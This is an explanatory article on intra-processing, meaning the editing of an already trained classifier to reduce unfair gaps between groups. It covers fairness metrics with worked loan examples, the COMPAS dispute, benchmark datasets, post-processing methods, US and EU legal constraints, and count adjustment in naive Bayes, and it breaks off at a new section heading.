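# Intra-processing: changing an already trained classifier to make it fairer

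## What makes a classifier unfair, and at what points can it be corrected?

Algorithmic fairness is the area of machine learning research concerned with automated decisions that harm some groups more than others. Lenders, employers and courts use software to sort people by how likely they are to repay a loan, do a job well or commit another crime. Such software can be accurate on average and still make most of its serious mistakes about one sex, race or age group. One way to correct this is intra-processing, in which engineers change the parameters or structure of an already trained model to make its predictions fairer.

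Much of the current interest in classifier fairness dates from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend over the following two years, 44.85 percent of African Americans had received a high risk score, compared with 23.45 percent of white defendants. The program's maker, Northpointe, disputed the charge of bias. In *AI Fairness 360*, the paper that introduced IBM's open-source toolkit of that name, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) describe the dispute as fundamentally about which measure of fairness is right. The literature contains at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, by a count they cite, but work on intra-processing mostly uses only a few.

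### Scores, thresholds and parameters

A classifier is a function that takes what is known about a case (the features, X) and returns a guess, Ŷ, about something unknown (the label, Y). In fairness research, Y and Ŷ are usually each either 0 or 1. For a loan, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves.

Most classifiers compute Ŷ from a score, usually a number between 0 and 1, that is higher when Y = 1 appears more likely. The prediction is 1 if the score reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. A lender who lowers t approves more people who will repay and also more who won't.

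The parameters are the numbers in the function that are adjusted during training. A logistic regression has one weight per feature and a constant, while a neural network has matrices of weights, often with millions of numbers. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, write the score as f_θ(x), where x is one person's features and θ stands for all the parameters. After training, they choose the threshold t that performs best on validation data, which are labelled cases kept out of the original training.

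A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, across which one compares how people are treated. Bellamy and colleagues note that there is no universal list of protected attributes because the choice depends on the application. Researchers commonly reduce the attribute to two groups, 0 and 1, even when it clearly has more than two values.

Deleting A from the data does not solve the problem, because other features carry much of the same information. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a zip code that stands in for race. Even without a strong proxy, *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that many features, each weakly correlated with sex and useless alone for guessing it, can together allow an accurate guess, and that training will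 use them if that raises accuracy. The disparity may then be spread thinly over many parameters, with no single input responsible.

The disparity can also have several origins. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) mentions bias already present in the data, unrepresentative samples, and the limitations and objectives of the learning algorithm itself.

### Measuring the gap between groups

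Suppose a lender runs a classifier on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and later learns which of them were qualified.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| of whom approved | 20 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| of whom approved | 10 | 5 |

The simplest comparison ignores qualification altogether. Statistical parity difference is the rate of positive predictions in one group minus the rate in the other (the bar reads "given"):

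P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The lender approved 30 of 100 people in group 0 and 50 of 100 in group 1, a difference of 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Zero would mean parity. This example follows Bellamy and colleagues, who subtract the historically privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a negative value indicates a disadvantage for the unprivileged group, here group 0. Le Quy and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so it helps to check the order before interpreting the sign.

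The remaining measures also depend on the true label. A group's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of its qualified members whom the lender approved, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified members whom the lender approved, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). The TPR is 20/40 = 0.50 for group 0 and 45/60 = 0.75 for group 1, and the FPR is 10/60 ≈ 0.167 for group 0 and 5/40 = 0.125 for group 1.

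Equal opportunity difference compares the true positive rates only:

TPR₀ − TPR₁ = 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25

Among applicants who would have repaid, those in group 0 had a 50% chance of getting a loan and those in group 1 had a 75% chance.

Equalized odds is a stricter requirement, and a yes-or-no one. It holds when TPR₀ = TPR₁ and FPR₀ = FPR₁. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it, and offered equal opportunity as a weaker version for cases where what matters is that deserving people get their chance. The lender in the example violates both equalities. To express the violation as a number, many studies use the average odds difference:

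½ [(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (TPR₀ − TPR₁)] = ½ [0.042 − 0.25] ≈ −0.10

The two gaps in this average can cancel when they have opposite signs. Here the lender was slightly more lenient towards unqualified applicants from group 0, which offsets part of the large gap against qualified applicants from that group. A classifier with a true positive gap of −0.10 and a false positive gap of +0.10 would have an average odds difference of zero, even though it violates equalized odds in both rates. Le Quy and colleagues avoid this by adding the absolute values of the gaps, which gives about 0.29 for the loan figures on a scale from 0 to 2.

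*Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), by Savani, White and Govindarajulu, proposed the term intra-processing, but it contains some mistakes on these points. Its count formula for the true positive rate divides by the true positives of both groups, where the standard definition divides by the qualified members of the group being measured. On the loan figures, this gives 20/65 and 45/65, a gap of −0.38 instead of −0.25. (The probability expression printed beside the formula is correct.) Savani and colleagues also wrongly state that equal opportunity and equalized odds are identical when labels and groups are binary. If the lender had approved 30 of the 40 qualified applicants in group 0, both true positive rates would be 0.75 and equal opportunity would hold, but the false positive rates would still differ, at 0.167 and 0.125. The experiments may well be unaffected,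 since they used the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which defines the measures in the standard way.

None of these measures registers whether the predictions are any good. A lender who rejects everybody treats both groups identically and satisfies every criterion above. Researchers therefore report performance next to fairness, often as balanced accuracy:

½ (TPR + TNR)

TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the lender rejected, and both rates are calculated over all applicants together. The lender approved 65 of the 100 qualified people and rejected 85 of the 100 unqualified ones, so balanced accuracy is (0.65 + 0.85)/2 = 0.75. Rejecting everybody would give 0.5. When one label is rare, plain accuracy can make such a useless classifier look good. In Bank Marketing, a dataset of telephone sales calls, customers who declined outnumber those who subscribed by about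 7.5 to one, so a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 88 percent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against treating any such measure as a single exact number, because estimates for small groups vary so much by chance. In the loan example, the equal opportunity difference is calculated from 40 people in one group and 60 in the other. Its standard error is about 0.10, so the observed −0.25 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from roughly −0.44 to −0.06. The measure also can't show whether a gap comes from unjustifiable bias or from a legitimate feature that is unevenly distributed between the groups.

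### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender had a perfect classifier and approved every qualified applicant, 40 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and nobody else. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so equalized odds would hold. Statistical parity difference would still be −0.20, because the base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified, differs between the groups.

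The general rule is short. If both groups have the same true positive rate T and the same false positive rate F, then the approval rate in a group with base rate p is pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting one group from the other gives

statistical parity difference = (p₀ − p₁)(T − F)

When the base rates differ, this is zero only if T = F, meaning that a qualified applicant has no better chance than an unqualified one. *Classification* proves the same result for scores. If the label is binary and the base rates differ, no score that carries any information about the label can satisfy both requirements.

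Hardt and colleagues consider statistical parity a poor definition of non-discrimination because it can rule out a classifier that is correct for everyone. It also allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves both at the same rate. Their argument depends heavily on the label Y, though. *Classification* notes that the labels practitioners use often reflect existing inequality and injustice, and equalizing error rates measured against a bad label does little good. Some advocates of statistical parity also start from a different premise, that all groups have an equal claim to what is being distributed.

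A further conflict involves calibration, which requires that scores match the actual rate of positives in every group, so that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves that calibration within groups and a score-based counterpart of equalized odds can both hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Northpointe defended COMPAS by appealing to predictive parity, a close relative of calibration, while ProPublica pointed to error rates, so each side could be right by its own measure. For the same reason, a claim that a method "removed the bias" from a model is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the method targeted.

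### The datasets that recur

Six datasets recur in tests of intra-processing. The details below come from Le Quy and colleagues for Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, from Savani and colleagues for CelebA, and from Marcinkevičs and colleagues for the two medical datasets. MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care.

| Dataset | Contents | What the classifier predicts | Protected attributes |
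|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 records from US census data of 1994 | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex, race, age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 US defendants, 2013–2014 | Reoffending within two years | Race, sex |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 records of a Portuguese bank's phone campaigns, 2008–2013 | Whether a client opens a deposit | Age, marital status |
| CelebA | Over 200,000 photographs of celebrities | Whether the person is smiling, or young | Skin tone |
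| MIMIC-III | Critical care admissions at a large hospital | Death in hospital | Age, marital status, insurance type |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients | Pneumonia, or an enlarged central chest region | Sex, ethnicity |

Papers that use the COMPAS dataset do not all use the same version of it. Le Quy and colleagues describe a cleaned version with 6,172 records, Angelozzi and Arcolezi work with 5,050, and Savani and colleagues describe a version with over 10,000 defendants. Papers also code the label differently. Bellamy and colleagues count "did not reoffend" as the favourable outcome, whereas other studies treat reoffending as the positive class. Switching between these codings only flips the sign of statistical parity difference, but it changes which people equal opportunity difference compares. Under the first coding it compares people who did not reoffend,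 and under the second, people who did. Small differences between two papers' COMPAS figures are therefore probably not worth much attention.

Some of the group labels are also rough. CelebA has no suitable skin tone labels, so Savani and colleagues generated them with another classifier, dropped the images where its confidence was below 70 percent, and checked 1,000 of the rest by hand. Marcinkevičs and colleagues grouped MIMIC-III patients by age, with a cutoff at 78, and by whether their insurance was public or private. They caution that not all such groupings are clinically meaningful.

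### Three places to make a correction

Bellamy and colleagues group the remedies by which part of the process someone can change. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing adds a fairness goal to the training, such as a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. Post-processing corrects the model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by reversing decisions close to the threshold.

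The same three stages still organise Angelozzi and Arcolezi's 2026 benchmark. Which methods a practitioner can use depends largely on their access to the data and the model. Retraining requires the original data and training pipeline, which a hospital or bank that bought its model may never have had. Correcting outputs requires only black-box access, which means seeing the model's predictions but not its parameters. *Classification* records a common objection to this approach, that it often applies openly different thresholds to different groups. Someone with access to the trained model's parameters can also use intra-processing, though its exact place among the three stages is somewhat disputed.

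## What is intra-processing, and how does it differ from in-training and after-output methods?

Savani, White and Govindarajulu coined the term "intra-processing" in 2020 with a common situation in mind. An engineer downloads a large neural network that somebody else has trained on general data, then adapts it to a narrower task by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly and with small steps. The programming library PyTorch, for instance, offers image networks that took dozens of hours to train on graphics processors. If the adapted network treats groups unequally, Savani and colleagues point out, pre-processing and in-processing (also called in-training) would both mean training the whole network again from scratch. Post-processing works only on the outputs, so it makes no use of the weights, even though the engineer has them.

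"Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks" defines an intra-processing method as an algorithm that takes a trained model and a dataset, usually not the original training data, and outputs a new model whose predictions on the task are less biased. The algorithm typically updates the model's weights or adds to them. The paper's own algorithms are all for neural networks, but the definition is not limited to them.

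Marcinkevičs and colleagues describe a second situation, in which one clinical centre trains a network to read chest X-rays and several others adopt it. The centres have different patients, so one may worry about differences between ethnic groups and another about differences between the sexes. The original developers can't train for concerns they don't know about, but each centre can adjust its own copy using its patients' records.

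### The four types as functions

The types are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs. D_train denotes the original training data, D_valid the validation data, f_θ a trained model with parameters θ, and Ŷ its predictions.

- Pre-processing: D_train → new training data, on which someone then trains a model as usual
- In-processing: (D_train, D_valid) → a model f
- Intra-processing: (f_θ, D_valid) → new parameters θ′, and so a new model f_θ′
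- Post-processing: (Ŷ, D_valid) → a function h that converts the model's outputs into final decisions

The last three follow the formal definitions of Savani and colleagues, and the first follows their informal description.

In-processing and intra-processing can use the same update rule. A procedure that adjusts weights to shrink the gap between groups is in-processing if it starts from an untrained model and intra-processing if it starts from a trained one. Savani and colleagues converted an existing in-processing algorithm to intra-processing. An algorithm is suitable for conversion if it runs on any network architecture and doesn't depend on a special way of setting the initial weights. For the converted version, Savani and colleagues advise taking smaller steps and making gentler changes to the early layers.

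Their definition of post-processing contains a small mistake. They write h as a function from a score between 0 and 1 to a decision of 0 or 1. Such a function must treat two people with the same score alike, whatever their groups, which would exclude the methods they compare their own with. Hardt and colleagues give a better definition, in which the final decision may depend only on the score R, the protected attribute A, and possibly a random draw, so the function is h(R, A).

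### The shared objective

Savani and colleagues give all of these methods one goal:

φ = ρ if μ < ε, and φ = 0 otherwise

Here ρ is performance, measured by balanced accuracy, and μ is the amount of bias, for instance the absolute value of the statistical parity difference. The tolerance ε is 0.05 in the experiments.

The lender from the previous section has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and a statistical parity difference of −0.20, so φ is 0. If the lender narrows the gap to 0.06, φ is still 0. At a gap of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.70, φ rises to 0.70. A lender who rejects everybody has no gap and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so φ is 0.5. This useless lender scores higher than the original one, and any φ of 0.5 or less is no better than the score for rejecting everybody.

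The jump also makes φ hard to optimize. When a model is well outside the tolerance, a small change to its weights leaves φ at exactly 0, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. An algorithm must either search by trial and error or replace φ with a smoother objective.

The pruning procedure of Marcinkevičs and colleagues instead searches for the least biased model that reaches a minimum performance. This suits a hospital that knows how many diagnostic errors it can accept but has no specific fairness target.

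### What each type needs

| | Original training data | Model weights | Validation data with the protected attribute | Attribute at decision time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Yes | No | Useful for checking | Usually no | A full training run |
| In-processing | Yes | Produces its own | Useful for checking | Usually no | A full training run |
| Intra-processing | No | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Less than retraining a large model |
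| Post-processing | No | No | Yes | Usually yes | Very little |

Savani and colleagues chose settings so that each intra-processing method took roughly 30 minutes on a small network of ten layers with 32 units each. They recommend post-processing when time is short or the weights are unavailable, and intra-processing when higher performance matters or the model predicts a continuous quantity. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) point out in *BiMi Sheets* that a post-processing method for yes-or-no predictions works equally well whether the original data were tables, images or text. An intra-processing method, by contrast, has to suit the kind of model it changes.

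Marcinkevičs and colleagues hold that intra-processing differs from post-processing essentially in its access to the parameters and in whether it needs the protected attribute at decision time. Their methods use the attribute while adjusting the network, but the adjusted network doesn't need it to make decisions. The two entries marked "usually" in the last two rows of the table have exceptions.

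Intra-processing lets developers leave the protected attribute out at decision time, but they still have to build the model that way. In the original work on intra-processing, Savani and colleagues include the attribute among the features x, so their networks may use it for every prediction, before and after the adjustment.

The other exception is a form of post-processing. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, leave the original model as a black box and train a second model, g, to correct it. The final prediction is Ŷ + g(x). They train g to keep this sum close to the original prediction, while a third model tries to guess each person's group from the result and g is penalised when the guess succeeds. The correction depends on the features, so it needs no group label at decision time as long as the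 features leave it out. It doesn't need the true labels Y either. On Adult, COMPAS and a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, it came within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy of the in-processing method it imitates. On Adult, both lost over two points compared with the uncorrected model. (The two groups' rates of favourable predictions ended up nearly equal, which Eberhard and colleagues call equalized odds. It is statistical parity.)

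### Three ways to correct outputs

Savani and colleagues compared their algorithms with three post-processing methods, and later studies often use the same three. Savani and colleagues' one-line descriptions of these methods are imprecise, so a fuller explanation of each follows.

**Reject option classification**, from a 2012 paper by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, changes decisions only in a band around the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Suppose the boundary is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone in the advantaged group gets the unfavourable one. The method therefore changes outcomes for both groups, although Savani and colleagues mention changes only to the protected group. It has the same effect as setting a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the advantaged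 group, and a wider band moves the two thresholds further apart.

**Equalized odds post-processing**, a method by Hardt and colleagues, in its simplest form adjusts a model's yes-or-no decisions using four probabilities. For each group, it sets the chance of final approval for people the model approved and for people it rejected. These probabilities determine the group's false positive and true positive rates. The method chooses the probabilities that make each rate equal across groups with the lowest expected loss from errors. This is a linear program with four unknowns, which a computer solves almost instantly.

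The lender's false positive rates were 0.167 for group 0 and 0.125 for group 1, and its true positive rates were 0.50 and 0.75. Both rates are worse for group 0, and randomising the model's decisions for that group can't improve both. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the best solution leaves group 0's decisions unchanged and makes group 1's less accurate. In group 1, the lender keeps each approval with probability 0.633 and approves each rejected applicant with probability 0.1. The true positive rate in group 1 is then 0.633 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.50, and the false positive rate is 0.633 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.167. Equalized odds now holds, but group 0 is no better off, balanced accuracy has fallen from 0.75 to 0.67, and half of the qualified applicants in group 1 are refused a loan instead of a quarter.

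If the model provides scores rather than only decisions, the lender can also set a separate threshold for each group and, if no pair of thresholds equalizes both rates, choose randomly between two thresholds within a group. For equal opportunity alone, one fixed threshold per group is enough. The group for which the model predicts worst still limits the result. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data about that group.

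**Calibrated equalized odds** is meant to keep scores calibrated while making error rates more equal between groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) start from scores that are calibrated in each group. Such scores can almost never satisfy full equalized odds as well, so they equalize only the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or one weighted sum of the two. They define these rates on scores, so the generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who are truly positive, and the generalised false positive rate is the average score among people who are truly negative.

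The method takes the group with the lower error and, for randomly chosen members, replaces the score with the group's base rate μ. This keeps the scores calibrated but discards everything the model knew about those people. The share of members affected is

α = (c_worse − c_better) / (c_base − c_better)

where c_worse and c_better are the error rates of the two groups, and c_base is the rate the better-served group would have if everyone in it received the score μ.

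Suppose the lender's groups have generalised false negative rates of 0.30 (group 0) and 0.20 (group 1), and base rates of 0.4 and 0.6 as before. Giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.6 would produce a false negative rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. So α = (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.5, and half of group 1 receives the score 0.6 regardless of their records. The false negative rates now match at 0.30. But group 1's generalised false positive rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, while group 0's is still 0.20, so that gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.25. If the lender then approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more, all the people with replaced scores get loans, and the gap in actual approvals may widen too.

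If group 0's rate had been above 0.40, α would have exceeded 1 and no solution would have existed. Pleiss and colleagues found no solution for COMPAS, because matching the false positive rate for African American defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than their base rate alone. The method worked on Adult but widened the gap in false positive rates between men and women. It did little harm only on a dataset of 906 heart patients, where the two age groups had similar error costs from the start. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random whose information to ignore. They also prove that, unless the original classifiers can be improved, no method can do better on errors while keeping calibration and the equal-error requirement.

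Despite these examples, there is a theoretical case for post-processing. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of Y = 1 given a person's features and group, then the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds needs only that score and the group. For an imperfect score, they bound the extra loss by a multiple of the score's distance from the ideal one. So the better the original model, the less there is to gain by changing its parameters. But real models can be far from ideal, and Pleiss and colleagues cite work by Woodworth and others showing that post-processing can be suboptimal under certain assumptions.

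### Eight applicants

Two corrections can agree on all the available data and still differ. In a small example, a model adds two features, x₁ and x₂, and approves applicants whose total is 2 or more. Among the eight applicants in the validation data, it approves one of four in group 0 and three of four in group 1, so the statistical parity difference is −0.5.

An engineer with access to the parameters sets the weight of x₂ to zero and lowers the threshold to 1.5. An engineer who sees only the scores leaves them unchanged and applies a threshold of 1.5 to group 0 and 2.5 to group 1.

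| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | Group | Old total | Original model | Weight of x₂ set to zero | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| (1.5, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| (1.5, 1) | 1 | 2.5 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
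| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| New applicant: (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | Approve | Reject | Approve |

Both corrections approve the same people, two of the four in each group. They match because x₂ equals the group number for all eight applicants, so ignoring x₂ has the same effect as requiring one more point from group 1.

The new applicant belongs to group 0 but has x₂ = 1. The edited model uses only x₁, which is 1, and rejects the applicant. Group thresholds would approve the applicant, because the total of 2 is above group 0's threshold of 1.5. The original model would have approved this person too, so the edit denies a loan to a member of the disadvantaged group.

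Which decision is better depends on what x₂ stands for. If it is a neighbourhood code unrelated to repayment, the edited model correctly ignores it. If it is a qualification that predicts repayment but that fewer people in group 0 have had the chance to earn, the edited model ignores good evidence about someone who has it. Neither the eight validation records nor any fairness measure calculated from them can show which decision is better.

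The group thresholds are awkward too, because they give different decisions to two applicants with identical features, both at (1, 1), if one is in group 0 and the other in group 1. The edited model always gives both applicants the same decision.

### Group membership and the law

That last difference matters legally. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A classifier that scores job applicants could well count as such a test, and group thresholds are different cutoffs. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race and sex, among other characteristics. Except in some cases, notably home loans, its implementing regulation generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, so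 a lender may not know the group it would need to apply a group threshold.

An edited model applies the same rule to everyone, which makes it legally safer, though perhaps not entirely safe. Because the engineer chose the new weights by looking at group outcomes, a rejected applicant could argue that race or sex shaped the model. The lender may also struggle to find validation data that record the protected attribute, for the same reason that group thresholds are impractical.

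In the European Union, equality law likewise restricts treating individuals differently because of their sex or ethnic origin. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Data protection law separately prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so under data protection law, a bank correcting a gap between men and women has to follow only the ordinary rules.

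The EU's AI Act contains an exception for correcting bias. The original Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop the systems, or have them developed, and market them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A clinic that bought its X-ray model, for example, can now rely on the exception.

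The current text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, permits the use of special categories of data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

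The deletion rule suits intra-processing. A hospital can use patients' ethnicity to adjust the network, delete those records, and run the network without asking new patients for theirs. Group thresholds require each new patient's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. This is an inference from Article 4a's conditions, since the article doesn't directly address decision time. The ban on sharing also makes access to the weights more important, because a hospital can't simply send its ethnicity data to the vendor under this exception and may have to make the correction itself.

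Changing the weights also has legal consequences. The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as, roughly, a change after the system reaches the market that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. An organisation that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and an unplanned edit to a purchased model could count as one. The Act also defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so what Savani and colleagues call "validation data", which their algorithms use to adjust weights, would legally count as training data.

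## How are trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and regression models adjusted?

Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, reduced the gap between groups by editing the probabilities stored in a trained classifier, ten years before Savani and colleagues named intra-processing. The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2020 (TU Delft, *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*, 2020). Naive Bayes parameters are little more than counts of the training data, so one can follow exactly what an edit does.

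### Changing the counts in naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier stores how common each feature value is among positive cases and among negative cases. To score a person, it multiplies the relevant figures together, as if the features were unrelated to each other once the label is known. That assumption is the "naive" part, and it's rarely true. The version that Calders and Verwer edit also stores the rate of positives in each group. Its odds that a person is positive are

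P(Y = 1 | x, a) / P(Y = 0 | x, a) = N(1, a)/N(0, a) × ∏ₖ P(xₖ | Y = 1)/P(xₖ | Y = 0)

where N(y, a) is the number of training records in group a with label y, and ∏ₖ means multiplying over all the features.

The lender from the earlier sections has 40 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants in group 0, and 60 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants in group 1. Among qualified people, 60 percent own a home and 30 percent have a short work history. Among unqualified people, the shares are 40 and 45 percent. Suppose an applicant in group 0 owns a home and has a short work history. The odds that this applicant is qualified are 40/60 × 0.60/0.40 × 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, which is a probability of 0.4, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant in group 1 with the same two characteristics starts from odds of 60/40, ends with a probability of 0.6, and gets the loan.

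An ordinary naive Bayes model would treat the group as one more feature and store P(A | Y). Storing P(Y | A) instead gives the same predictions before any editing, but it lets an engineer change one group at a time. With P(A | Y), the two groups' shares of the positives must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

Allgood, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *That's Not Fair*, a student project at Carleton College, describe the procedure for a single model. With group 0 as the disadvantaged group, it runs as follows:

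1. Classify the training data and subtract group 0's approval rate from group 1's. Stop if the result is zero or less.
2. Compare the number of approvals with the number of people whose true label is positive.
3. If there are too few approvals, add 1 percent of N(0, 1) to N(1, 0) and subtract the same amount from N(0, 0). This makes group 0 look more often qualified than it was in the data.
4. Otherwise, add 1 percent of N(1, 0) to N(0, 1) and subtract the same amount from N(1, 1), which makes group 1 look less often qualified.
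5. Recalculate the probabilities from the new counts and go back to the first step.

Only the four counts change. The feature probabilities stay as they were.

The lender approved 30 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1. This total of 80 is below the 100 who were qualified, so the first pass adds 1 percent of 40 to group 0's positives, changing its positive and negative counts from 40 and 60 to 40.4 and 59.6. After 25 passes they are 50 and 50. The homeowner in group 0 now has odds of 1 and a probability of 0.5, and gets the loan. If that person was the last of the 20 group 0 needed to match group 1, both groups now have 50 approvals, nobody in group 1 has lost one, and the procedure stops. If the model had begun with more than 100 approvals, the procedure would have started by taking some away from group 1.

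Step 2 is meant to keep the total number of approvals near the number in the data. However, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, point out that the total can end up somewhat off because the stopping rule depends only on the gap. They also added a check that cancels the last change and stops if any count falls below zero, which can easily happen when one group is small. If group 0 has 10 negative records and group 1 has 2,000, a single pass would subtract 20 from 10.

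### The same decisions from group thresholds

The edit multiplies the odds of everybody in a group by the same number, c, the new ratio of positives to negatives divided by the old one. A person's new probability therefore reaches 0.5 exactly when the old one reached

t = 1/(1 + c)

For group 0, c = (50/50)/(40/60) = 1.5, so t = 0.4. The lender could have made the same decisions, including those about future applicants, by leaving the model unchanged and approving everyone in group 0 who scored at least 0.4. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) lists the method as "adjusting thresholds" in naive Bayes.

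So Calders and Verwer's procedure fits the definition of intra-processing, but it has none of the practical advantages described in the previous section. It needs each applicant's group at decision time, and it raises the same legal difficulty as openly using two cutoffs. It also leaves the feature probabilities unchanged. Editing those could do something thresholds can't, such as weaken the influence of a zip code that stands in for race.

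The procedure departs slightly from the definition by using the original training data, but it does not need to. An engineer with only the stored counts could run the loop on validation data, and would need the true labels only to count the positive people.

The paper's other two approaches rely more on changes to training. One trains a separate naive Bayes model on each group, so that owning a home, for example, can count for more in one group than in the other. It then balances the two models with the same kind of count adjustment. Splitting the data is part of training, but the later balancing is intra-processing and again amounts to moving each group's threshold. The last approach adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination. It is in-processing because it estimates this variable while fitting the model.

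The available evidence on performance favours the paired models. In Kamishima and colleagues' experiments, these models achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than other fairness-aware classifiers, including some that build a fairness constraint into training. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, Kamiran and colleagues report that their whole family of techniques, which includes the naive Bayes adjustment, cut the gap to an acceptable level without losing too much accuracy. Calders co-authored both the technique and that assessment. Allgood and colleagues, who had no stake in the technique, ran the single and paired versions on seven datasets and found a trend towards fairer predictions, although the size of the improvement depended on the dataset and the size of the initial gap.

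Accuracy is also a problematic measure here, because Calders and Verwer had biased labels in mind. When qualified women are wrongly labeled "unqualified", a model that correctly approves them has lower measured accuracy.

### Why the average score can mislead

This crude loop does better than methods with an explicit fairness constraint. Kamishima and colleagues suggest this is because it counts the decisions that people actually get, while the competing methods equalize the probabilities that the model assigns.

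Two groups can have the same average score but very different approval rates. Suppose four people in group 0 all score 0.4, and four people in group 1 score 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The average is 0.4 in both groups, so a method that compares averages makes no correction. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1.

Kamishima and colleagues call equality in the model's own probabilities "model-based independence" and equality in the final decisions "actual independence". They attribute the difference between the two to the threshold and to errors in the model's probabilities, which arise because no simple model matches the true distribution. Naive Bayes is especially prone to these errors because it counts two features that carry the same information as separate evidence, which pushes scores too close to 0 or 1.

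They tested the explanation by changing two other methods to aim for actual independence. The methods were logistic regression trained with a fairness penalty and reject option classification (described in the previous section). They report that both became drastically fairer. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because only the kind of independence changed in each method.

But counting decisions has two drawbacks. Like Savani and colleagues' φ, the count changes only in jumps. A loop that adjusts two or four numbers can still use it, but gradient descent on hundreds of weights can't. The lender may also want to change the threshold later, and a correction made for 0.5 may not hold at 0.6. Both problems have led researchers to compare the groups' entire score distributions.

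### Matching the groups' score distributions

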